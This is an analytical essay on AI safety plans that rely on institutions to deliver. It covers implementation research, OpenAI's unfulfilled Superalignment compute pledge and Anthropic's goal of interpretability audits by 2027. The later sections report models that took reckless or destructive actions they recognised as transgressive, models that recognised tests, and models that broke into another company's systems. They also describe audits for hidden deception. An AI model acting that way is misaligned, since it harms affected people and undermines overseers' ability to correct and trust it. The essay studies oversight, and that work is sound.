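# AI safety plans that depend on things institutions rarely deliver

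## The argument and the terms it uses

Many proposals for building advanced artificial intelligence safely depend on an action that someone has yet to take. For example, a company may have to stop training a model, or a legislature may have to pass a law before a certain kind of system exists. Critics object that institutions have a poor record of taking such actions in time and at full strength, so a plan that counts on them is weaker than it looks. Scholars of public administration have argued over a version of this objection since the early 1970s, and psychologists have measured a related error in how people forecast their own work.

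Almost every such plan uses a few common terms. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks; Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Aesop's fable about belling the cat shows the difficulty in a simple form. Quade (1980) retells it in *Implementation* for analysts who advise governments. A cat is killing so many mice that the mice hold a council. A young mouse proposes putting a bell on the cat's neck so that everyone can hear her coming and reach the holes in time. The others applaud, until an old mouse points out that nobody has said who will put the bell on. The rest of the plan is sound, but its success depends on one act that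 no one at the meeting has offered to perform.

A required intervention is an act that a plan needs in order to succeed and that has not yet happened. Delivery means it happens in time and at the strength the plan assumed.

### From the record to the odds

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The plan needs X by time T.
2. Comparable Xs have seldom come by their T.
3. So the plan's chance of success is lower than its authors imply.

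The second premise can greatly change a plan's estimated chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan works 80% of the time if its intervention arrives and 10% of the time if it does not. An author who assumes the intervention will arrive will put the chance of success at 80%. If interventions of this kind arrive on time in three cases out of ten, the chance is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, which is 31%. The three in ten is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. Much of the dispute is over which past cases are comparable, because a different set will give a different share.

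The conclusion is also modest, since a plan with a 31% chance of working can still be the best one available. Some authors never made the forecast that the argument corrects. They may recommend a treaty without predicting one, and may do so because they think the odds are poor and hope to improve them. The criticism applies when somebody treats the recommended treaty as if it already existed, and so neglects the 10% chance that it never comes and something else has to replace it.

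### Never, late and weakened

An institution fails to deliver when it never acts, acts late, or takes a weaker action than the plan assumed. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) opens with construction projects that illustrate late and weaker delivery. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a transcontinental railway reach the west coast by 1881, but workers did not drive the last spike until 1885. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal promised a stadium with a retractable roof for the 1976 Olympics, but the roof was not in place until 1989. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish early in 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down building opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million.

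The harm from a delay depends on whether the need expires. A railway that opens four years late is still useful, but a stadium roof finished thirteen years after the Games came too late to serve them. A safety check that has to precede the release of a particular AI model is more like the roof. On the day the deadline passes, nobody can tell whether a missing action is late or will never happen.

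Weakened delivery is the easiest to miscount, because the institution does deliver something. Quade describes how opponents who failed to stop a new policy can weaken it afterwards. They place unsympathetic people high up in the enforcement agency, or write rules that condone existing practice. They may also set a high threshold for violations and leave the agency with the whole burden of proof. The law still takes effect on the promised date, so it would count as a success in a tally of laws passed.

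### Why planners expect to be on time

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time and cost of one's own project despite knowing that similar projects overran. They traced it to the kind of information people use. A planner who takes the inside view adds up the steps of the task at hand, while one who takes the outside view forecasts from how long similar tasks took. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and felt it was making good progress, but the project took eight years.

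Buehler and his co-authors tested the idea on 37 psychology students who were finishing honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked them to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit the thesis, and then to give two more dates, one assuming everything went as well as it could and one assuming everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had called most accurate. About half missed even their worst-case dates, which averaged 48.6 days. These averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so they understate how late the students were.

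Students who predicted a longer wait tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. But nearly all the predictions were too short.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of the thoughts they voiced concerned their plans for the work, 3% things that might go wrong, and 7% their past experience with similar work. When the researchers told another group to connect past experience to the prediction, the optimistic bias disappeared. Deliberating in committees may not protect institutions from the error. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that Buehler and other colleagues later followed hundreds of business students and found groups even more over-optimistic than individuals.

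Two results in the 1994 paper count against the argument. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish overestimated the time, and a critic of another person's plan may well do the same. Also, among 62 students whose coursework had an outside due date, only 38.7% finished when they said they would, but 80.6% met the due date. A date that someone else sets and enforces seems more reliable than one people set for themselves, which matters when a company or legislature is free to move its own deadlines.

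However, coursework is small compared with a statute or a treaty. A student can finish a thesis more or less alone, while the interventions in AI safety plans usually need the consent of many people. The classic evidence on work that needs such consent comes from a jobs programme in California.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration had $23 million for public works in Oakland that were supposed to create some 3,000 jobs for the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. In the central project, the Port of Oakland was to build an aircraft maintenance hangar with federal money and lease it to World Airways, which would hire local people. *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, traces what happened. The agency and the airline bargained at length over whether the government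 could take money back if the hiring fell short. In 1968 the port asked for nearly $5 million more, and the agency took until 1969 to refuse. Nobody awarded the contracts for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971. By then the project had produced perhaps a hundred jobs, few of which had gone to the people it was meant to help.

Pressman and Wildavsky found that the program's problems had causes "of a prosaic and everyday character": participants had to give one approval after another and then keep to what they had agreed. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), a review of their book's influence, points out that Congress had voted the money, local leaders seemed well disposed and there was little open conflict.

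They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed and treated each as an independent event. If every agreement has probability *p*, the chance of getting all of them is *p*⁷⁰. That is about 2.8% when *p* is 95%, and about 49% when *p* is 99%. At 95%, fourteen agreements are enough to bring the chance below half. The two authors concluded that people should expect new programmes to fail, or at best to start slowly. "The cards in this world are stacked against things happening", they wrote, in a passage that Hayes (2001) quotes at length in *Can Implementation Work?*

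Even the failure in Oakland, the founding case in this literature, is disputed. After a favourable review of the book in the *New York Times*, the city's mayor, John Reading, wrote to the paper that a marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them held by minorities. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, tried to settle the question but could not, because the employment statistics covered five counties around San Francisco Bay and would not show a change in one city. If the mayor was right, at least some of what looked undelivered in 1971 was only late.

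### Bowen's reply

Governments do build hangars, which they would hardly ever manage if the 2.8% figure were literally true. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, answered that multiplying 70 independent probabilities misuses probability theory, since it gives each participant only one chance to say yes and assumes that no agreement affects any other. In practice, officials who are refused come back with a new offer, and repeated attempts make success much more likely. If each attempt at an agreement succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)², and the chance for the whole programme is that figure raised to the power of 70.

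| Chance of agreement per attempt | One attempt each | Two attempts each | Three attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 0.0001% | 6% | 57% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 84% | 99% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Bowen also pointed to packaging, in which an organiser bundles many decisions into a few. Ten packages with a 95% chance of agreement each give the programme about a 60% chance of success, compared with 2.8% for seventy separate decisions, provided that participants accept items they dislike for the sake of the others in the package. A bandwagon effect also helps. If the first ten agreements each have a 95% chance and their success raises the chance of each of the other sixty to 99.5%, the programme has a 44% chance of success.

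The reply is a good one, and it shows that a long chain of approvals is not inherently hopeless. It is less reassuring for a plan with a deadline. At 80% per attempt, seventy agreements take 87 or 88 attempts on average, which comes to five years if the attempts happen one after another and each takes three weeks. Bowen's list of tactics also includes policy reduction, which means asking for less. Some plans that would have failed may therefore succeed late through persistence or in a weaker form through reduction. An administrator in Oakland might count either result as a success, but a safety plan might still lack what it needed. Persistence also assumes that a refusal depends partly on luck or on the terms offered. If one of the seventy participants is firmly opposed, asking a third time will probably get the same answer.

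In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) gives the numbers themselves little weight. He reviewed the whole exchange and found no empirical basis for the probabilities anyone had put into the formula. He also judged that the model fits only one special case of how programmes come about. The Oakland arithmetic is best read as a demonstration of how fast small doubts compound. An estimate for a particular law or pledge has to come from the record of similar laws and pledges.

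Even a well-kept record is a limited guide to what an institution will do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, explains why by comparing rain with traffic police. People's plans don't affect the chance of rain, but drivers' behavior affects the chance of meeting a patrol, because drivers and police respond to each other. In his model, a higher fine reduces speeding at first. The police then find patrols less worthwhile and cut them back, and speeding returns to its old frequency, with less enforcement than before. Tsebelis extends the result to regulated industries and the agencies that oversee them, where stiffer penalties on paper would lead to fewer inspections. The model needs particular assumptions about what each side prefers, and he had only indirect evidence for it, but its warning for forecasters applies more widely. A legislature that has missed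 its last five deadlines may act differently once the stakes or the other players change. A company that expects it to miss the sixth may also prepare less for the law, which in turn affects what the law can achieve.

### Five questions for every case

Because so much depends on which cases count as comparable and on what counts as arrival, the same facts have to be on record for each one:

1. What did the plan need?
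2. Who had to act?
3. By when?
4. What arrived?
5. What took its place?

The Oakland programme's scheme for training workers can serve as a test case. The programme needed the training because few of the long-term unemployed had the skills for aircraft maintenance. World Airways, the EDA, the state employment department and units of two federal departments all had to approve the scheme before the hangar began to hire. After nearly two years of reviews, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed it in 1968, so no training took place. Early in 1969 the airline also replaced its original hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities.

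## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it dissolved the team at the centre of that work. A pledge of this kind ought to be among the easier interventions to deliver, because a company needs almost nobody else's consent to set aside some of its own computers for its own researchers. The jobs programme in Oakland, by contrast, depended on the consent of a port, an airline and several federal departments.

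### An automated researcher and the machines to run it

In 2023 developers aligned chatbots mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The method works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) predicted that the method would fail for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The company thought it could arrive within the decade.

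The new Superalignment team had four years to solve the core technical problems. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at this research as a human expert, and then use it to work out how to align its more capable successors. Before anyone could trust such a system, the team would have to train it on tasks too hard for people to judge without help from other AI systems. The team would then search the system's behaviour and internal workings for problems, and finally train some models to be misaligned on purpose to check that its tests caught them.

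Leike gave a timetable in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview. The team wanted to know which techniques would work by mid-2025 and to be mostly done with the automated researcher by mid-2026, which left a year to work on aligning superintelligence. If AI capabilities advanced too slowly to produce a useful researcher, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If capabilities advanced quickly enough and the team still fell short, Leike said, OpenAI would have to tell the public.

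The plan depended on computing power, or compute. Leike told another podcaster, Rob Wiblin, in August 2023 that the most promising methods were those that improve with more compute. For example, more compute would give human evaluators better AI assistance and let an automated method inspect every part of a large model. The automated researcher would need the most, because its value lay in running many copies. Leike thought that if machines took over 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, output could rise a thousandfold, but only with enough hardware to run them. He also said that no existing method was ready to run at scale, so the need would be modest at first and grow later.

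### Four readings of 20%

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Wiblin that the total covered everything the company had access to and everything it had ordered. But nobody seems to have settled how to spread the 20% over the four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for *Fortune*, Kahn (2024) quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said there was never a clear way to calculate the figure. According to this source, the team did not know whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with the bulk in the fourth year.

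The difference is large. The table shows how much computation OpenAI would have released under each reading by the time the team closed and by the end of the pledge. Amounts are percentages of the computation produced in one year by the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, assuming that yearly output is fixed. The last two rows assume the same total as the 5% reading.

| Reading of the pledge | First ten months | All four years |
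|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 16.7% | 80% |
| 5% each year | 4.2% | 20% |
| 2% a year for three years, then 14% | 1.7% | 20% |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 0.8% | 20% |

On the first reading, OpenAI reserves a fifth of the machines for the whole period. On the second, it provides a fifth of one year's output in four instalments. The first amounts to four times as much computing power over the full term. After ten months, the most generous reading amounts to twenty times as much as the least generous one.

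Under all four readings, the pledge would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, a hypothetical rate, the total over four years would be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times the 2023 amount. The generous reading would then come to 5.3% of that total, and the 5% reading to 1.3%. One of Wiblin's listeners had raised this worry, and Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that it was far more than three times as much.

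A yearly minimum, stated in hours of chip time, would have removed most of the ambiguity in OpenAI's promise. Without one, a manager could turn down almost any request for computing power in the first three years and still claim to be keeping the promise.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Instead it drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra capacity between budgets, but the sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests, and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. They said Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

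All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their equity in the company, or both. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. No internal budget has become public to confirm or refute the account. The strongest on-the-record support comes from Leike, who wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. He gave no percentage, so his posts support the claim of a shortage but do not establish its size.

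Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work at the company. The sources thought that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case the boardroom fight explains less of the failure than it seems to.

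Even if every detail in Kahn's account is right, OpenAI may not have broken the literal promise. A team on the least generous schedule would also have received far less than 20% in its first ten months, and Leike himself expected the heavy use to come later. The refused requests are more damaging, because a slow start is harder to justify when researchers are already asking for more machines. According to one source, the shortage kept them from pursuing their more ambitious ideas.

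The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The experiments were a small-scale version of the problem of people supervising a superintelligence, and were part of the plan's work on tasks that humans cannot judge.

The quarterly budget also helps to explain how a promise that needed so few people's consent could fail. Four years contain sixteen quarters, and in each one the team had to compete again for its share against other uses of the same chips. If it had a 95% chance of success each quarter, and the quarters were independent, its chance of keeping its share throughout would be only 44%. As with the Oakland figures, these probabilities are invented, and the quarters are probably not independent, since a leadership that refuses once is likely to refuse again. But an internal pledge that looks like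 a single decision can turn into a long series of them. Leike had told Wiblin that OpenAI's making the commitment voluntarily was a sign of how serious the company was, but no one outside the company could enforce it.

### The dissolution and OpenAI's account of it

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

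Salib (2024) argues in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the departures are strong evidence that the company had abandoned the problem of AI safety, since researchers who fear advanced AI would not otherwise give up the best place to work on it. This fits Leike, who said he resigned over OpenAI's priorities. It fits Sutskever less well, since he had tried to remove the chief executive six months earlier and left saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

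OpenAI described the change as a merger of the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a close link between safety and capabilities. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took seriously the idea that the merger could help, while granting that critics had good reason for doubt. The arrangement has some merit. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *An Alien Mind*, observes that concrete progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general progress in AI, and gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But a merged team has no separate budget, which makes it even harder for outsiders to tell whether the company is keeping a promise about resources.

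That summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI to describe its steps towards the 20%, or else to state what percentage it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of July that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The next day Altman posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted by NDTV).

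Part of this defence is sound. The 2023 announcement called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. Critics who describe it as a promise to one team overstate what OpenAI wrote. But Altman's version also changed what the compute was for. In 2023 OpenAI pledged it to aligning superintelligence, which it described as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. "Safety efforts" could include that existing work, so a company could meet the 2024 version by counting things it already did, without giving the original plan any more compute.

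### Where the work went

Because OpenAI dispersed the staff, no one team took over the Superalignment plan. Two later teams had related names but different jobs. The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work). OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. Some of its projects moved to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026.

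Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team had seven people and was meant to promote the company's mission. OpenAI confirmed to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, that it had reassigned the members. Counting this team as a second Superalignment team would make OpenAI's record look worse than it is.

The Safety Systems group is more relevant because its work included aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Its head, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 during a reorganisation that placed OpenAI's safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

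OpenAI still pursues the aim of the 2023 plan, though the team no longer exists. In September 2026 Pachocki listed an automated AI researcher, which would help with the alignment problem, as part of OpenAI's first priority. He reported that the company's newest model was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but judged that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Under Leike's timetable, the automated researcher should have been mostly finished that summer. Leike had allowed that slow progress in AI capabilities could excuse a delay, but that excuse does not apply, because Pachocki expects AI systems to do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

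Pachocki wrote that OpenAI invests heavily in alignment but didn't say what share of its compute goes to it. The company has published a figure for the monitoring it introduced for its riskiest work after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. This monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The match with the 20% pledged in 2023 is a coincidence. If the monitoring covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add 5% to the company's total, and that compute would go to watching models, not to research into aligning them. Monitoring does have a practical advantage over the 2023 pledge, because the compute devoted to it rises automatically with the work it covers.

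OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards and the alignment of its models. Leike told Filan in 2023 that such audits needed people independent of the developer. The assessors could in principle report how much compute alignment research receives, though that is not their stated task.

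### The five questions

1. **What did the plan need?** Enough compute to run alignment methods, and eventually an automated researcher, at large scale.
2. **Who had to act?** OpenAI's leadership, in every quarterly budget.
3. **By when?** The pledge runs until July 2027, but the timetable called for proven techniques by mid-2025 and a nearly finished automated researcher by mid-2026.
4. **What arrived?** The team lasted ten months and, according to unnamed sources, received far less than 20%. For the team this was weakened delivery. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the company as a whole will meet the pledge.
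5. **What took its place?** OpenAI spread alignment work across its research organisation, made a broader promise about safety in general and, from August 2026, paid for monitoring of its riskiest work.

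## Interpretability audits that must be ready by 2027

OpenAI's Superalignment plan included searching an AI system's internal workings for problems before anyone relied on the system. Anthropic has a similar goal, which is that by 2027 interpretability (research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations) "can reliably detect most model problems". OpenAI's leaders could have handed over the promised chips simply by deciding to, but Anthropic's goal depends on discoveries that nobody can order, so the audits could come late even if everyone keeps their word.

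### The goal and its date

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the goal in April 2025. Developers mostly test a model by giving it tasks and reading its answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that this is a poor way to find deception, and compared it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted developers to scan a finished model, much as an MRI scans a patient, for flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power. They would then use further training to treat any flaws they found and scan the model again.

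Amodei said he would bet strongly on a scan of this quality within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If AI came that early, the full scan would arrive three to nine years after the systems that most needed it. One of his remedies was to limit exports of AI chips to China, to give democratic countries a lead of a year or two that they could partly use for interpretability work. Even if they used a full two-year lead to wait for the scan, the systems would still arrive at least a year too early, so interpretability would also have to advance faster than he expected.

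Amodei stated the 2027 goal in one sentence of the essay and did not explain how it relates to his longer estimate. It is probably a milestone toward the full scan, since otherwise Anthropic was aiming to finish several years sooner than its own chief executive expected.

The date is also ambiguous. "By 2027" can mean before 1 January 2027 or before the end of that year. On 6 December 2026, the first deadline is 26 days away and the second is almost thirteen months away. A critic who declares the goal missed in January 2027 is using the stricter reading.

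### What a clean result is worth

If a safety plan depends on the audit, the audit must find harmful tendencies that nobody has described in advance, and must do so after training ends and before the model is released. A clean result must also be good evidence that the model has no such tendency. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten new models has a severe hidden tendency and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects such tendencies with probability *d*, a model with a clean result still has one with probability 0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9).

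| Share of hidden tendencies the audit detects | Risk that remains after a clean result |
|---|---|
| No audit | 10% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 0.011% |

An audit that finds 60% of problems finds most of them but leaves more than two-fifths of the original risk. Anthropic could therefore meet its goal as worded and still lack a tool that is enough on its own to clear a model for release.

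### Features, circuits and probes

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Many of the numbers come from neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into one value, called an activation. In early image models, researchers found neurons that stood for recognisable things such as wheels or cars. In language models, Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. They attributed this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

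A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes a list of activations *x* and calculates the strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on of a very large number of candidate concepts, known as features. It then uses those strengths to build a reconstruction *x̂* of the original list. In the standard version, training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then label each feature by looking at which texts activate it most strongly, or have another AI model do this. One feature Amodei describes represents genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more. By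 that estimate, the features found covered at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

Circuit tracing maps how a model's features affect one another. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". As of 2025, Anthropic's researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

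A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the model's activations on each, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. A probe takes little compute to run, but somebody has to know what to look for and supply the examples. Researchers put so much effort into sparse autoencoders partly because they need no labels, and so might reveal a problem that nobody had thought of.

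### A planted flaw and a test against simpler tools

Amodei describes a trial audit at Anthropic in which a red team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools.

The game is the closest thing to a rehearsal of the audit that Anthropic wants, and the result is encouraging. But the blue teams knew there was a flaw to find, whereas an auditor of a new model does not know this and has to decide when to stop looking. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training. Some of the tools the teams used were not interpretability tools, so a team's success does not show that it needed to look inside the model.

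In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to be useful for ambitious tasks later, they should already be useful for something. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's request, even when a jailbreak (wording meant to trick the model into complying) disguises it. Using Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, they trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

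Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the detector worked on familiar kinds of examples but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the unfamiliar examples than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent. An auditor who read only the list of features could therefore miss information that was in the model.

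Smith and his co-authors qualified their conclusion, noting that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. The autoencoder had also helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which the probes could have exploited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of probing tasks, and found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at finding faults in datasets. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) cited a growing number of negative results on practical tasks.

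A linear probe detects only what its makers have examples of, so the success of probes does not make the audit workable. Probes are more useful for monitoring a model for known dangers.

### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once had two main goals, to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. It gave this work a lower priority after the negative results. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, announced a broader change. The team had moved from aiming to fully reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on tasks that researchers can test today.

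Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to fully understand how models work, but over the past year had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Eighteen months from that date is June 2028, which is past the 2027 deadline even on its looser reading.

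Lindsey did not present the change as a retreat. One reason for it was that colleagues increasingly need interpretability to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved. Another was that models' written reasoning may become less informative, because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team now works on monitoring misalignment that the model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Some of this work could bring the 2027 goal closer, even if it takes effort away from the full scan.

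### What interpretability added to the 2026 assessments

A system card, published with a new model, reports the tests its developer ran before release. Anthropic's 2026 cards regularly used interpretability. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, the company's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a third-party guide to the card, the features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, highlights a check for whether the model thought it was being tested without saying so. The researchers looked for signs of this in the activations, then suppressed the relevant representations to see whether the model behaved differently.

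This is a real contribution, since nobody could have learned it by reading the model's output. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, every behavioural result would be unreliable. But the researchers already knew they were looking for test awareness.

The June assessment of Claude Mythos 5 also used interpretability to explain behaviour that testers could already see. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it recognised these actions as transgressive at the time. A model that does not recognise a boundary may need different training from one that recognises it and goes ahead. The harder task for a safety plan is to find a tendency before the model acts on it.

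Much of the evidence still came from behavioural testing. *Overview*, another page of the guide to the April card, reports about 30 measures and 2,300 test sessions in the behavioural audit alone. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that severe and pervasive misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely. It based this judgement on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment, to which interpretability contributes. It also conceded that models may recognise tests more often than it believed.

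In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, citing recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Ideally, a reliable interpretability scan would have revealed the risk before the models' behaviour did.

### The time between releases

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and announced *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* on 9 June. It then published system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The gaps between these dates were 12, 21, 24 and 39 days.

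Not every release needs a full audit. For example, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. The time between versions of its most capable public model is a fairer measure of how often full audits are needed. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

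Developers also have to fit training and every other test into these intervals, and release dates alone do not show how many days the interpretability work took. Suppose a thorough audit takes three weeks, or 30% of a 69-day interval. If it found a problem, the developer would have to retrain the model and audit it again, as in Amodei's comparison with medicine. The two audits would take 61% of the interval, not counting the retraining.

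Auditors can save time by starting before a model is final. Anthropic trained its autoencoder for Mythos Preview on a snapshot from the later stage of training, though training after the snapshot could change what the auditors have examined. The deadline may also fall before the release date, because a developer's own staff use a model before the public does, and an audit that finishes on release day is too late to prevent harm from that earlier use. In its August report, Anthropic considered catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

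### Nanda's doubts and the optimists

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he now rejects the idea. The argument for it was that a deceptive AI can say whatever its testers want to hear, while faking its internal computations looks much harder, so testers should examine those computations. Nanda accepts this criticism of tests that rely on outputs, but thinks people have not held interpretability to the same standard. Its tools lose information and make errors even when the model is not trying to hide anything, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He doubts that any method will be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people without a breakthrough, though he allows that large numbers of AI researchers might produce one.

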